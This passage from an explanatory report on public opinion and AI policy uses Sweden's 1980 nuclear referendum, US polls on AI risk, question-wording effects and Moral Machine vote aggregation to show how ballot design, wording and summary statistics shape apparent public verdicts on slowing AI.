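These interviews covered policies rather than second choices between the lines, so they can't show for certain how a two-way vote would have gone. Against line 3 alone, line 1 would have needed about three quarters of line 2's voters to win. On policy alone it should have won them, since 87% of them wanted to use the twelve reactors. But 74% of Social Democratic sympathisers had voted for line 2, their own party's line, and only 5% for line 1. If a little over a quarter of line 2's voters had chosen line 3 rather than support the Conservatives' line, line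 3 would have won.

### What Sweden did with its reactors

Parliament decided in 1980 that all the reactors should close by 2010, a date that none of the lines had contained. A parliamentary committee reached it by assuming that each reactor would last 25 years and that the twelfth would start in 1985. Johansson and Westerståhl call the 25-year assumption a plain error, because engineers had designed the plants to last at least 40 years. The figure was not wholly new to voters, though, because Line 2's campaigners had promised in a leaflet, *Därför linje 2* (1980), to phase nuclear power out after using it for 20 to 25 years.

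In the meantime Sweden started the six remaining reactors, the last in 1985. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, parliament decided to close two reactors early, in the mid-1990s. Although the energy minister had called the decision irrevocable, the parties reversed it in 1991. A new agreement in 1997 dropped the 2010 deadline but led to the closure of the two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. Holmberg found that by 2008, 51% of Swedes wanted to use nuclear power in the long term and 31% wanted to phase it out. In 2010, the year the last reactor was supposed to close, parliament abolished the phase-out and allowed up to ten replacement reactors.

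The owners closed four more reactors for commercial reasons by the end of 2020. Parliament later removed the limit of ten, and in 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors. The six reactors that remain are the six that had not yet started up in March 1980 and would never have run under line 3.

### What a vote on "pausing" AI leaves out

Nurmi, a political scientist, argues in *Referendum Design* (1997) that referendums should offer only two options, because with three the result can depend as much on the counting rule as on the voters. He adds that a referendum is suitable only when an issue divides naturally in two. Even on nuclear power, which 86% of Swedish voters were willing to say they were mainly for or against, there were two natural yes-or-no questions, and the answers would probably have favoured opposite sides.

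"Should we pause AI?" has the same problem. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A voter could easily back one and oppose the other. The first had a minimum length and would have stopped the training of systems only slightly better than those already on sale, while the second had no time limit and would have left most current work alone.

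A yes to "pause" also doesn't show whether the person would still want one if rivals carried on. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say yes. Twenty of them mean a pause only if China stops too, 20 mean a six-month pause whatever China does, and 20 mean an indefinite halt whatever China does. If each group would rather have no pause than either of the other versions, every proposal loses by 80 votes to 20. That is an extreme case, but any version loses if as few as 11 of the 60 reject it. Offering "slow down" alongside "stop", as a CBS News poll did, gives people a middle option but leaves most of these details open.

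Voters may also answer no for different reasons. One might want no restrictions, and another might support a treaty but think a pause by one country would be useless.

Stating a condition doesn't help much if nobody can tell when it has been met. Lines 1 and 2 tied the phase-out to the electricity needed for employment and prosperity, which left later governments free to set a date, move it and finally drop it. A promise to pause AI "until it is safe" would leave governments similar freedom unless the ballot also named who decides what counts as safe.

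### Checking whether a list is fair

An organiser can check for some of these problems before the vote. The simplest check is to poll one random group with the full list and another with two similar options merged. If the winner changes from "full speed" to "slow down", the result depends on how the options are divided. The organiser can also test for this with a single sample, by asking people to rank the options and then recounting with each one removed in turn.

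It also helps to ask people what they want in their own words before showing them any options, and then count how many find nothing on the list that fits. About 30% of Swedes wanted to use nuclear power in the long term, but none of the lines offered that. Blank ballots are a poor measure of how many people lack a suitable option. Only 3.3% of voters left theirs blank, because most people whose preferred option was missing picked whichever line seemed closest.

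People who choose an option should also agree with what it says. Line 1 fails this test badly. Applying the test to an AI ballot would mean asking people who chose "pause" whether they still supported it once they knew how long it would last, what it would cover and what would happen if other countries refused to join. An official should be able to carry out the winning option without having to settle any of these points.

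Each policy added to an option needs a reason. Line 2 combined a decision about reactors with one about who should own them, so voters who liked only half of it had no good choice. Holding separate votes avoids this problem but raises others, including how to order the votes.

Finally, the main opponents should each accept the list, ideally before they know which version the polls favour. This is hard because each side has an interest in how the options are drawn up, but their objections are useful evidence. Most Swedish voters also disliked the division of the pro-nuclear side into two lines.

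### Letting citizens propose options

Parties draw up lists with their own elections and alliances in mind, as the Social Democrats did. Letting citizens add options gives parties less control over the list. Residents' petitions put most of the American data centre measures of 2026 on the ballot, including some that local officials would have preferred to keep off it. A citizen could likewise add "pause only if China does" to an AI ballot that offered only an unconditional pause.

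Collecting signatures takes money and organisation, however, so petitions often replace one small group of authors with another. An open list also attracts near-copies, some of them deliberate. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let about 1,000 Americans propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's. The organisers still had to decide which proposals were equivalent and remove the duplicates.

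Switzerland has a simpler way of dealing with copies. A petition with 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, and parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Until 1987 voters could not approve both, so those who wanted change had to split their votes between the two versions, and the existing law could survive even when most voters wanted to replace it. Now voters can approve both and say which they prefer if both pass.

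In the AI example, the 55% who want a slowdown could approve both licensing and the cap, and each would beat full speed by 55% to 45%. Everyone, including the 45% who voted against both, could then help choose between them.

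## Wording the question in polls about AI risk

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, order or context rather than by a change in the policy in question. Suppose pollsters ask half of a sample whether the government should forbid companies to build superhuman AI, and ask the other half whether it should allow them to. Both halves are judging the same policy, so if the share who would forbid it differs from the share who would not allow it by more than chance can explain, the difference is a framing effect.

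A gap between the results of two published polls can have several causes besides the wording of the question, because two organisations rarely ask the same kinds of people in the same week and offer them the same answers.

### Three results on the pace of AI

The 64% figure for "too fast" comes from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. According to Labow, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and the poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". These shares add up to 99%, so hardly anyone avoided choosing.

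Other polls have found both higher and lower shares of people saying "too fast". An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 put the share at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which only half said "too fast". That survey was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry made a top target when he ran for Congress. His poll has the lowest figure of the three, although he would presumably welcome evidence that the public wants AI to slow down.

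Bores's poll and AP-NORC's both took place in September, so timing can't explain the gap between them. The difference between registered voters and all adults can't explain it either. If about 70% of adults are registered and half of them say "too fast", about 97% of unregistered adults would have to say so for the total for all adults to reach 64%.

The answer options might explain it. If 22% of AP-NORC's respondents had chosen a "not sure" answer, drawn proportionally from the other three groups, its 64% would have fallen to 50%. Differences in recruitment and weighting could also have contributed.

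Some questions about pace measure whether people are surprised by AI's progress, not whether they welcome it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, and a slight majority said it was. A patient delighted by the speed of medical research could agree, while someone who had predicted rapid progress for years, and dreaded it, could disagree.

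### A middle answer

KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) reports that 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. When the Pew Research Center asked a similar question in June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally.

The gap between the Pew and NBC results could mean that worry grew by 20 points in 15 months. But if Pew had made the middle group choose a side, and they had split evenly, its figure would have been 69%. So a poll without a middle answer could have found almost the same result a year before NBC did, without anyone being more worried.

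The middle group is even larger abroad. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 42% felt equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned, and 16% were more excited. In most of these countries, a poll that made people choose between concern and excitement could produce a majority that didn't appear in the original answers.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 British survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 28% said AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said the opposite, and 43% said the risks and benefits were equal. Reporting only the first two figures would correctly show that pessimists were twice as common as optimists, but it would leave out the largest group.

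### Slowing, stopping and regulating

Polls on what to do about AI differ still more, because each presents a different choice. In March 2026 CBS News asked people to choose between restricting AI and promoting it (*poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, 2026). By September it was asking about slowing and stopping AI (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The safety group's survey in the table is from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The two Quinnipiac results are from Quinnipiac University (2026) and the university's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup conducted its 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the US to stay ahead of China in technology and was founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

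| Pollster or sponsor | People and dates | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 2,500 adults, 16–19 March 2026 | Restricting or promoting AI | More chose "restrict" |
| CBS News | Americans, September 2026 | Slowing or stopping AI development | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | Adults, March 2026 | Whether the government does enough to regulate AI | 74% no, 13% yes |
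| Quinnipiac | Americans, September 2026 | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI, and when | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Gallup and Schmidt's nonprofit | 3,128 adults, April–May 2025 | Safety rules, or AI as quickly as possible | 80% rules, 9% speed |

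CBS asked about AI development as a whole, while the Future of Life Institute asked about systems more capable than any person. Their results can therefore be consistent, even though one suggests that Americans don't want to stop AI and the other that nearly two thirds would halt its most advanced form. Someone who wants better medical software, but no superhuman AI until scientists can control it, could reasonably choose "slow" in the CBS poll and "not until proven safe" in the institute's.

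Neither organisation asked whether people want both a slowdown now and a ban later, so the two results together still don't show that most Americans do.

Some wordings make one answer easy to give. Independent safety standards, for example, sound like a benefit with no drawback. Support would probably have been lower than 86% if Quinnipiac had added that the standards might delay new medicines by a year, though nobody can say how much lower without testing that wording.

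### The same words a year apart

The best way to measure a change over time is to repeat a question exactly. Quinnipiac asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share of respondents who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. The share who said businesses weren't transparent enough about their use of AI rose from 73% to 76%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

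Views of AI's effects moved further. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. The share expecting the same in their own daily lives rose 11 points, to 55%, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The "don't know" group on education also shrank from 15% to 9%, so some of the new pessimists may have had no opinion a year earlier.

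Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly changed less. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

Long-running surveys of attitudes to AI are rare. When Dreksler and colleagues published their review of mainly American and British research in January 2025, they knew of none that tracked American attitudes. Researchers had also rarely tested whether their questions measured what they were meant to. Many claims about trends in opinion therefore rely on comparing polls from different pollsters, who word their questions differently.

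In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A newspaper could compare these figures and report that fear of extinction had doubled in 18 months, even though the questions were worded differently.

Concern probably rose, but even at the fastest rate among Quinnipiac's repeated questions above, about one point a month, the rise over 18 months would account for only half of the 36-point gap. This is a rough guide, because opinion may have moved faster on extinction than on daily life. Still, a "potential threat" is a weaker claim than the end of the human race, and a respondent can worry about the first while thinking the second very unlikely.

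Even within a single month, the figure is lower when the answer is worded more strongly. From 18 to 21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). All three figures are well below Quinnipiac's 73%, but a person can be concerned about a risk without calling it very serious.

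### Experiments on wording

A *split-sample experiment* removes doubts about differences in timing and sample. The pollster randomly divides one sample into groups and gives each a different wording. The groups differ only by chance, so a large enough gap between their answers must come from the wording.

In 2023, YouGov tested whether wording affected support for the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter. It gave each third of a sample a different version of the question, and support was 58%, 61% and 60%. This result is evidence against the view that pollsters can get whatever answer they like.

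It doesn't rule out moderate effects, though. If about 330 people saw each version, as in a typical sample of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about seven points, so a five-point effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The versions also described the same specific policy, with a fixed length, which left people less room to interpret it differently.

Support varied more when the wordings differed more. YouGov found 69% support in a separate poll whose question first mentioned that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, used a description they considered more neutral and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The two polls used different samples, so the 18-point gap may not be due to wording alone. In all of these polls, supporters outnumbered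 opponents by at least two to one.

The name used for the technology may also matter little. Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2018 survey in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked which applications used AI, robots, or both. The answers hardly differed. But that question was factual, and people may react more strongly to a word when deciding whether to ban something.

In a classic 1940 experiment on banning, American pollsters asked one group whether the US should forbid public speeches against democracy, and 46% said yes. They asked another group whether the US should allow such speeches, and 62% said no. Forbidding something and not allowing it are the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and support for a ban was 16 percentage points lower with that word. A campaigner against superhuman AI would therefore do better to ask whether the government should allow it, while a company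 that wanted to build it would benefit from the word "forbid".

### Agreeing with whatever is put

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, perhaps to be polite or to get through the questionnaire. Suppose 10 out of 100 people do this, and the other 90 split evenly on whether to pause AI. Then 55% will agree with "The US should pause AI development", and 55% will also agree with "The US should continue AI development without a pause". Each side can truthfully publish a poll showing a majority for its position.

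The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a very similar result in the 1970s. In one half of a sample, 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions were more to blame.

The remedy is to put both positions into the question and ask people to choose, as AP-NORC did with "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". This creates a smaller problem, because people reading a list tend to favour answers near the top and people hearing one tend to remember the last. Pollsters can average this out by varying the order. When AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,183 adults whether the country was heading in the right direction, it gave half of them the answers in reverse order.

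### One-sided arguments

Much larger gaps appear when a question gives reasons for only one answer. In the summer of 2024, two organisations polled Californians on Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. A late August poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found 70% in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

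The institute and the chamber each described the bill without giving the other side's case. The institute said the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions and their models caused a catastrophe. The chamber said it would create a new state regulator that could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that burdensome rules might drive jobs out of California.

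Both polls can be judged by whether the description of the bill is accurate, whether it includes drawbacks as well as benefits, and whether an informed opponent would accept the wording. The institute's description was broadly accurate but fails the other two tests. It left out the drawbacks, and an informed opponent would object to the wording because few people will defend a company that skipped "appropriate" precautions. The chamber's description fails all three tests, because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which very few small startups could afford. The chamber's 28% is therefore poor evidence of what Californians thought about the bill. The institute's 70% is better evidence, but probably too high.

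Checking the sample wouldn't have revealed any of this. *AI Toplines* (2026), also from AIPI, describes a poll of 1,007 likely voters recruited through web panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points and weights for age, education, race and past vote. The pollsters also adjusted for whether people had passed attention checks, but careful reading doesn't correct for a question that presents only one side.

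The Future of Life Institute's survey has problems by the same standard. Its headline finding is that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". This combines speed with regulation, so it leaves out people who want fast development under strict rules. The 5% wanted expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", which is a more extreme position than being content with the status quo. A year later, when concern about AI was higher, 27% of AP-NORC's respondents still thought the pace was about right. The institute asked about more advanced systems than AP-NORC did, but its 5% figure almost certainly understates how many Americans were content with the way things were going.

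Its figure of 64% against developing superhuman AI is stronger, if read with the condition attached. It includes both people who never want the technology and people who would accept it once scientists agree that it's safe. For expert-level AI, the institute reports the two groups separately, with 17% saying never and 40% saying not until it was proven safe and controllable. Calling all 57% opponents of the technology would be wrong, because most of them named a condition for accepting it.

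Gold's article on the Bores poll reports that voters think the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. If the question set those two against each other, it was one-sided as well, because few people like to side with billionaires and the choice leaves out Congress, the courts and independent regulators.

### Jobs against beating China

When pollsters ask about one goal at a time, people can support every goal. In the Gallup poll with Schmidt's nonprofit, about eight in ten Americans said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. The pollsters also asked people to choose between keeping rules on safety and data security, even if that slowed AI down, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. An advocate of faster development could cite only the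 first result.

This poll's sponsor is on one side of the debate, but the other side likes to quote the result. The question is fairly good because both answers state a downside. AP-NORC's list of government priorities, by contrast, let respondents rate each goal separately.

Forced choices have a weakness too, because the pollster decides what has to be given up. A poll might ask, "Should the US protect jobs even if China takes the lead in AI, or beat China even if many Americans lose their jobs?" A respondent who thinks retraining workers would help America compete has to accept a trade-off she doesn't believe in. If she picks jobs, the pollster may count her as willing to let China lead, though she never said that.

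Which option wins a poll can depend on which downside the question mentions. A poll could ask whether to slow AI down "even if your pension fund loses money" or "even if technology companies earn less", though a slowdown might do both. A fair trade-off question includes the most important likely downsides of each option, and people who disagree about AI will often disagree about what those are.

### Words that people understand differently

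People may take "superintelligence" to mean a computer that is good at chess, a system that does every job better than people, or a machine that turns on its makers, as in films. If a pollster doesn't define the word, 60% support for a ban could combine opinions about all three.

The Future of Life Institute gave people short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking about their development. The share who wanted development stopped, permanently or until proven safe, was 57% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI. The difference suggests that respondents distinguished between the two, although most who objected to one would have objected to the other.

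A definition can also push people towards an answer. "AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every task" describes a capability. Adding "and that its makers may be unable to control" gives respondents an argument for a ban, and adding "and that could find cures for cancer" gives them an argument against one. Pollsters who brief people at length before asking have more room to include both arguments.

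### What people have just been thinking about

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the US should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, and only about 37% said yes. When the pollsters asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, the figure rose to 73%. Many people felt obliged to offer the same access they had just demanded for their own side.

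A pollster could easily skew answers about AI by accident through the order of the questions. Someone who has just said that China should accept limits on training powerful AI may find it awkward to say that the US shouldn't. Asking about the US first would remove that pressure and might well lower support for American limits. Earlier questions about fake videos, lost jobs and rogue machines could also make people more likely to say AI is developing "too fast" than earlier questions about new medicines would.

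News reports usually give one question and one percentage, so it is hard for readers to tell what order the questions were asked in. Pollsters can test whether the order affects the answers by reversing two questions for half the sample. If they don't, they should at least publish the whole questionnaire in order.

### Opinions made up on the spot

People will answer questions about things they have never considered. In the late 1970s, researchers led by George Bishop asked Cincinnati-area residents whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Many people would probably also take a position on an invented "Frontier Computing Act", based on what its name suggested to them.

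Most people have heard of AI and many use it, but Gold reports that it came last among 13 issues that voters in the Bores poll said they cared about. Someone may have a settled feeling that AI is moving too quickly but no view on licences for training large models. Their answer to a question about licences then depends heavily on its wording. Dreksler and colleagues note that many surveys assume people are familiar with AI without checking.

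Two polls on jobs show what can happen to people who are unsure. YouGov (2026) reported in February that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 7% expected it to increase them and 12% expected no effect, which leaves about 18% who were unsure. In May, CBS News (2026) published a survey of 2,064 adults, also conducted by YouGov, with no "not sure" answer:

| AI's expected effect on jobs | February, with about 18% unsure | May, no "not sure" answer | Change |
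|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 63% | 65% | +2 |
| Increase | 7% | 18% | +11 |
| No effect | 12% | 17% | +5 |

This comparison isn't a true experiment, since the wording was only similar and the polls were three months apart. But YouGov's figures had not changed significantly since September 2025, so the missing "unsure" option is the most likely cause of the difference. If the unsure group had answered like everyone else, about 77% of respondents in the May poll would have expected fewer jobs. Most of them seem to have chosen the optimistic or neutral answers instead. In both polls, nearly two thirds of Americans expect job losses, but the share expecting gains is more than twice as large in one as in the other.

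### When the direction is clear

Polls on AI still have value. A single percentage depends on the wording, but a result is much harder to dismiss when it points the same way across many wordings from pollsters with different interests. For such a result to be wrong, all of the wordings would have to bias answers in the same direction, and by enough to hide the true majority.

Polls with different sponsors and wording agree most clearly that few Americans want AI to develop faster. The answer closest to that position got 8% in a poll by AP-NORC, a news agency working with a university research centre; 5% in one by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits; and 9% in a Gallup poll sponsored by a nonprofit concerned with winning a technological race. AP-NORC asked only about pace, while Gallup's question set speed against safety rules. For "too slow" to overtake "too fast"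 in the AP-NORC poll, at least 28% of all respondents would have to switch directly from one to the other. That is possible, but nothing in YouGov's experiment on the six-month pause suggests that ordinary changes of wording have such a large effect.

Polls also consistently find more pessimism than optimism about AI's effects on society, though the split is less lopsided. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 51% of respondents were pessimistic and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos also found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

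Agreement between polls is weaker evidence if they share a fault. Questions about pace seldom mention the downsides of a slowdown, so the polls could all overstate support for one. Gallup's question is reassuring because it did mention slower development, and the result was just as one-sided. But it didn't mention losing to China, and a question that did might produce a much smaller lead.

The argument also applies only to the general direction of opinion on which the polls agree. They are good evidence that far more Americans want AI to slow down than to speed up, but much weaker evidence that a majority wants a six-month pause, a licensing law or a permanent ban on superhuman AI, because wording has more influence on answers about specific proposals. In polls on Senate Bill 1047, different wording was enough to turn a large majority in favour into a plurality against.

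## Reducing many answers to one figure

Even if a question is perfectly worded, the pollster still has to turn hundreds of answers into one figure. There are usually several honest ways to do this, and they can lead to very different headlines.

### Dropping people who are unsure

Suppose 42% of citizens support a pause in AI development, 33% oppose it and 25% are unsure. The pause doesn't have majority support. But if the pollster leaves out the unsure group and divides 42 by the remaining 75, the headline becomes "56% of those with a view support a pause".

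The 56% is a reasonable forecast of a referendum if unsure people stay at home or split the way everyone else does. But if more than 17 of the 25 unsure people voted no, the pause would lose.

In early 2026 the Annenberg surveys asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. The first three columns below are from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the last leaves out the unsure:

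| February–March 2026 | Federal government | States | Not sure | Federal, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52% | 15% | 33% | 78% |
| Democrats | 57% | 15% | 28% | 79% |
| Independents | 45% | 17% | 38% | 73% |
| Republicans | 47% | 15% | 37% | 76% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 38% | 20% | 42% | 66% |

One newspaper could report that Americans prefer federal leadership by more than three to one, while another could report that a third of Americans don't know who should lead. The centre's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, gave the 52% figure without mentioning the third who were unsure.

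Excluding unsure respondents also changes comparisons between groups. Democrats were ten points more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government, but only three points more likely among people who made a choice. Most of the party gap therefore arose because Republicans were more often unsure.

Neutral answers cause similar problems. In the same survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% did neither. Gallup's March poll found 71% opposed and 27% in favour, leaving almost nobody in the middle, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Opposition looks 22 points higher in Gallup's poll, but without the neutral group Annenberg's figure is 70%, so the two polls probably measured much the same opinion.

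Leaving people out of a percentage is sometimes the right choice. Of all adults in the spring survey, 29% worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. Another 30% weren't working. Without them the share is 41%, the figure the press release gave for employed people. Excluding them makes sense because someone without a job can't lose it to AI. That reasoning doesn't apply to people who are unsure about a pause, since they will still have to live with the decision.

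### Mean and median

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Sixty say 1% and 40 say 50%. The mean, the sum of the estimates divided by the number of people, is 20.6%. The median, the middle estimate when they are put in order, is 1%.

The choice between them can decide the policy. Take the citizen in the report's first example, who should favour speeding up AI only if she puts the chance of disaster below about 9%. If everyone shared her values, a government that relied on the median would speed up, and one that relied on the mean would slow down. A majority vote would side with the median, since 60 of the 100 forecasts are below 9%. (The median voter theorem establishes a related link between medians and majorities.)

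The mean reflects how high the 40 worried people's estimates are. If they said 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 36.6%, while the median would stay at 1%. But a few careless or extreme answers can also shift the mean. If one person changes 1% to 100% as a protest, the mean rises by about one percentage point.

The median usually stays the same after such changes, but it can jump. If 11 of the 60 people at 1% moved to 50%, the median would go from 1% to 50%, while the mean would rise only to 26%. A newspaper could then report that the public's estimate had grown fiftyfold, although 89% of people hadn't changed their minds.

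### Averages that conceal division

If everyone in a country rates AI at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, the mean is 5. If half the people in another country choose 0 and the other half choose 10, the mean is also 5. So is the median, which is the midpoint of the two middle answers when the number of answers is even. A moderate policy might suit everyone in the first country and no one in the second. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, distinguishes the two countries because it is 0 in the first and 5 in the second.

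Heavy users of AI in Annenberg's summer survey are a milder, real example. Asked about AI's effect on the US over the next ten years, 16% expected it to be very positive, 13% somewhat positive, 37% equally positive and negative, 16% somewhat negative and 13% very negative. Scored from +2 to −2, their answers average 0.03, which is almost exactly neutral, even though fewer than four in ten gave the neutral answer.

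An average can also stay the same while individuals' views change. The share of adults who expected AI to harm the country barely changed between spring and summer. But Annenberg had interviewed most of these people twice, and the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some of them must have become more hopeful and others more worried, though careless answering probably explains part of the difference.

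Net scores, which subtract the negative share from the positive share, have the same weakness. Annenberg's net score was −38 for AI's effect on the US and China and −39 for its effect on the accuracy of online news. The scores are almost identical, but 30% of people were unsure about the effect on the US and China, and only 9% were unsure about the effect on news.

### Merging "somewhat" with "strongly"

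The Annenberg Public Policy Center's headline figure of 61% opposed to local data centres adds together people who somewhat and strongly opposed them. The full answers were:

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Neither | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, February–March | 7% | 15% | 30% | 18% | 31% |
| All adults, June–July | 5% | 9% | 25% | 16% | 44% |
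| Democrats, February–March | 3% | 13% | 27% | 19% | 37% |
| Democrats, June–July | 4% | 6% | 21% | 16% | 54% |
| Independents, February–March | 11% | 8% | 30% | 20% | 31% |
| Independents, June–July | 5% | 9% | 33% | 12% | 41% |
| Republicans, February–March | 10% | 18% | 33% | 15% | 24% |
| Republicans, June–July | 6% | 13% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Strong opposition grew by 13 points while mild opposition shrank slightly, so the merged figure, which rose from 49% to 61%, understates how much feeling hardened. It would have risen by the same amount if the whole increase had been in mild opposition. People didn't necessarily go straight from support to strong opposition, since some may have moved from neutral to mild while others moved from mild to strong.

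An accurate headline about the party figures could also suggest either agreement or a divide between the parties, depending on whether it reports all opposition or only strong opposition. Most Democrats (69%), independents (53%) and Republicans (54%) oppose local data centres, but Democrats are the only group in which a majority is strongly opposed (54%, compared with 41% of independents and 36% of Republicans).

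Among independents, the merged figure rose by only two points while strong opposition rose by ten. The summer survey included 157 independents, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, so neither change is strong evidence of a real shift in opinion.

Pollsters combine groups of people as well as answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first release of the spring results, reported in May that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The August edition reported 61% for the same interviews, although the national total was still 65%. It counted 162 independents instead of 115, mainly because it included people who gave no party.

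Merging answers has the largest effect when "somewhat" is the middle of the scale. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. When asked how beneficial AI would be for society, 25% chose one of the two lowest answers, 49.5% chose "somewhat beneficial" and 25.5% chose one of the two highest. Adding the middle group to the highest answers gives 75% who thought AI would be at least somewhat beneficial, while adding it to the lowest gives 74.5% who thought it would be at most somewhat beneficial.

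Whether to count "somewhat" answers also affects comparisons of risk and benefit. If they are counted, 86% called AI risky for society and 75% called it beneficial, so the two views look almost equally common. Without them, the shares are 49% and 26%, which makes the risk view nearly twice as common.

### Averaging people's values

Researchers have also averaged people's values to build a system that makes decisions. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should kill. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of these choices from 1.3 million people to build a model that could choose on everyone's behalf.

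The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, including how many elderly men or dogs would die, whether the victims were passengers, and whether they were crossing legally. For each visitor, they then estimated the list of 23 weights, or *vector*, that best explained that person's choices. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome a score, and the car picks the outcome with the higher score. The researchers averaged the 1.3 million vectors because a car in an emergency has no time to consult them all.

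A version with two weights shows that averaging can produce a choice most people oppose. Suppose 70 out of 100 people give −2 for each dead passenger and −1 for each dead pedestrian, and the other 30 swap those weights. The averages are −1.7 per passenger and −1.3 per pedestrian. If the car must kill one passenger or one pedestrian, it kills the pedestrian, as the majority wants. If it must kill two passengers or three pedestrians, killing the passengers scores −3.4 and killing the pedestrians scores −3.9, so it kills the passengers, even though the majority would vote to kill the pedestrians.

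Averaging gives a minority some influence. To find how much, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simplified population with a majority and a minority. They assumed that everyone within a group has the same vector, that people report their vectors directly, and that all vectors have the same length, so nobody counts for more than anyone else. They also assumed that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction.

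Under these assumptions, the angle between the two groups' vectors measures how much they disagree. At 90° they disagree about half of all choices, and at 180° about every choice. The extended version of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the minority's share of disputed cases as a ratio. It is the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, their formulas give:

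| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes the minority wins if everyone is honest | Disputes it wins if only the minority misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 84.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 28.2% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | 14.9% |

When everyone is honest, the minority always wins less than its 30% share. It does worst when the groups disagree most, because nearly opposite vectors mostly cancel out and what remains points in the majority's direction.

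A minority can do better by exaggerating. In the first row, its true vector lies 30° from the majority's, but it does best by reporting one about 115° away, which moves the average most of the way to its true position.

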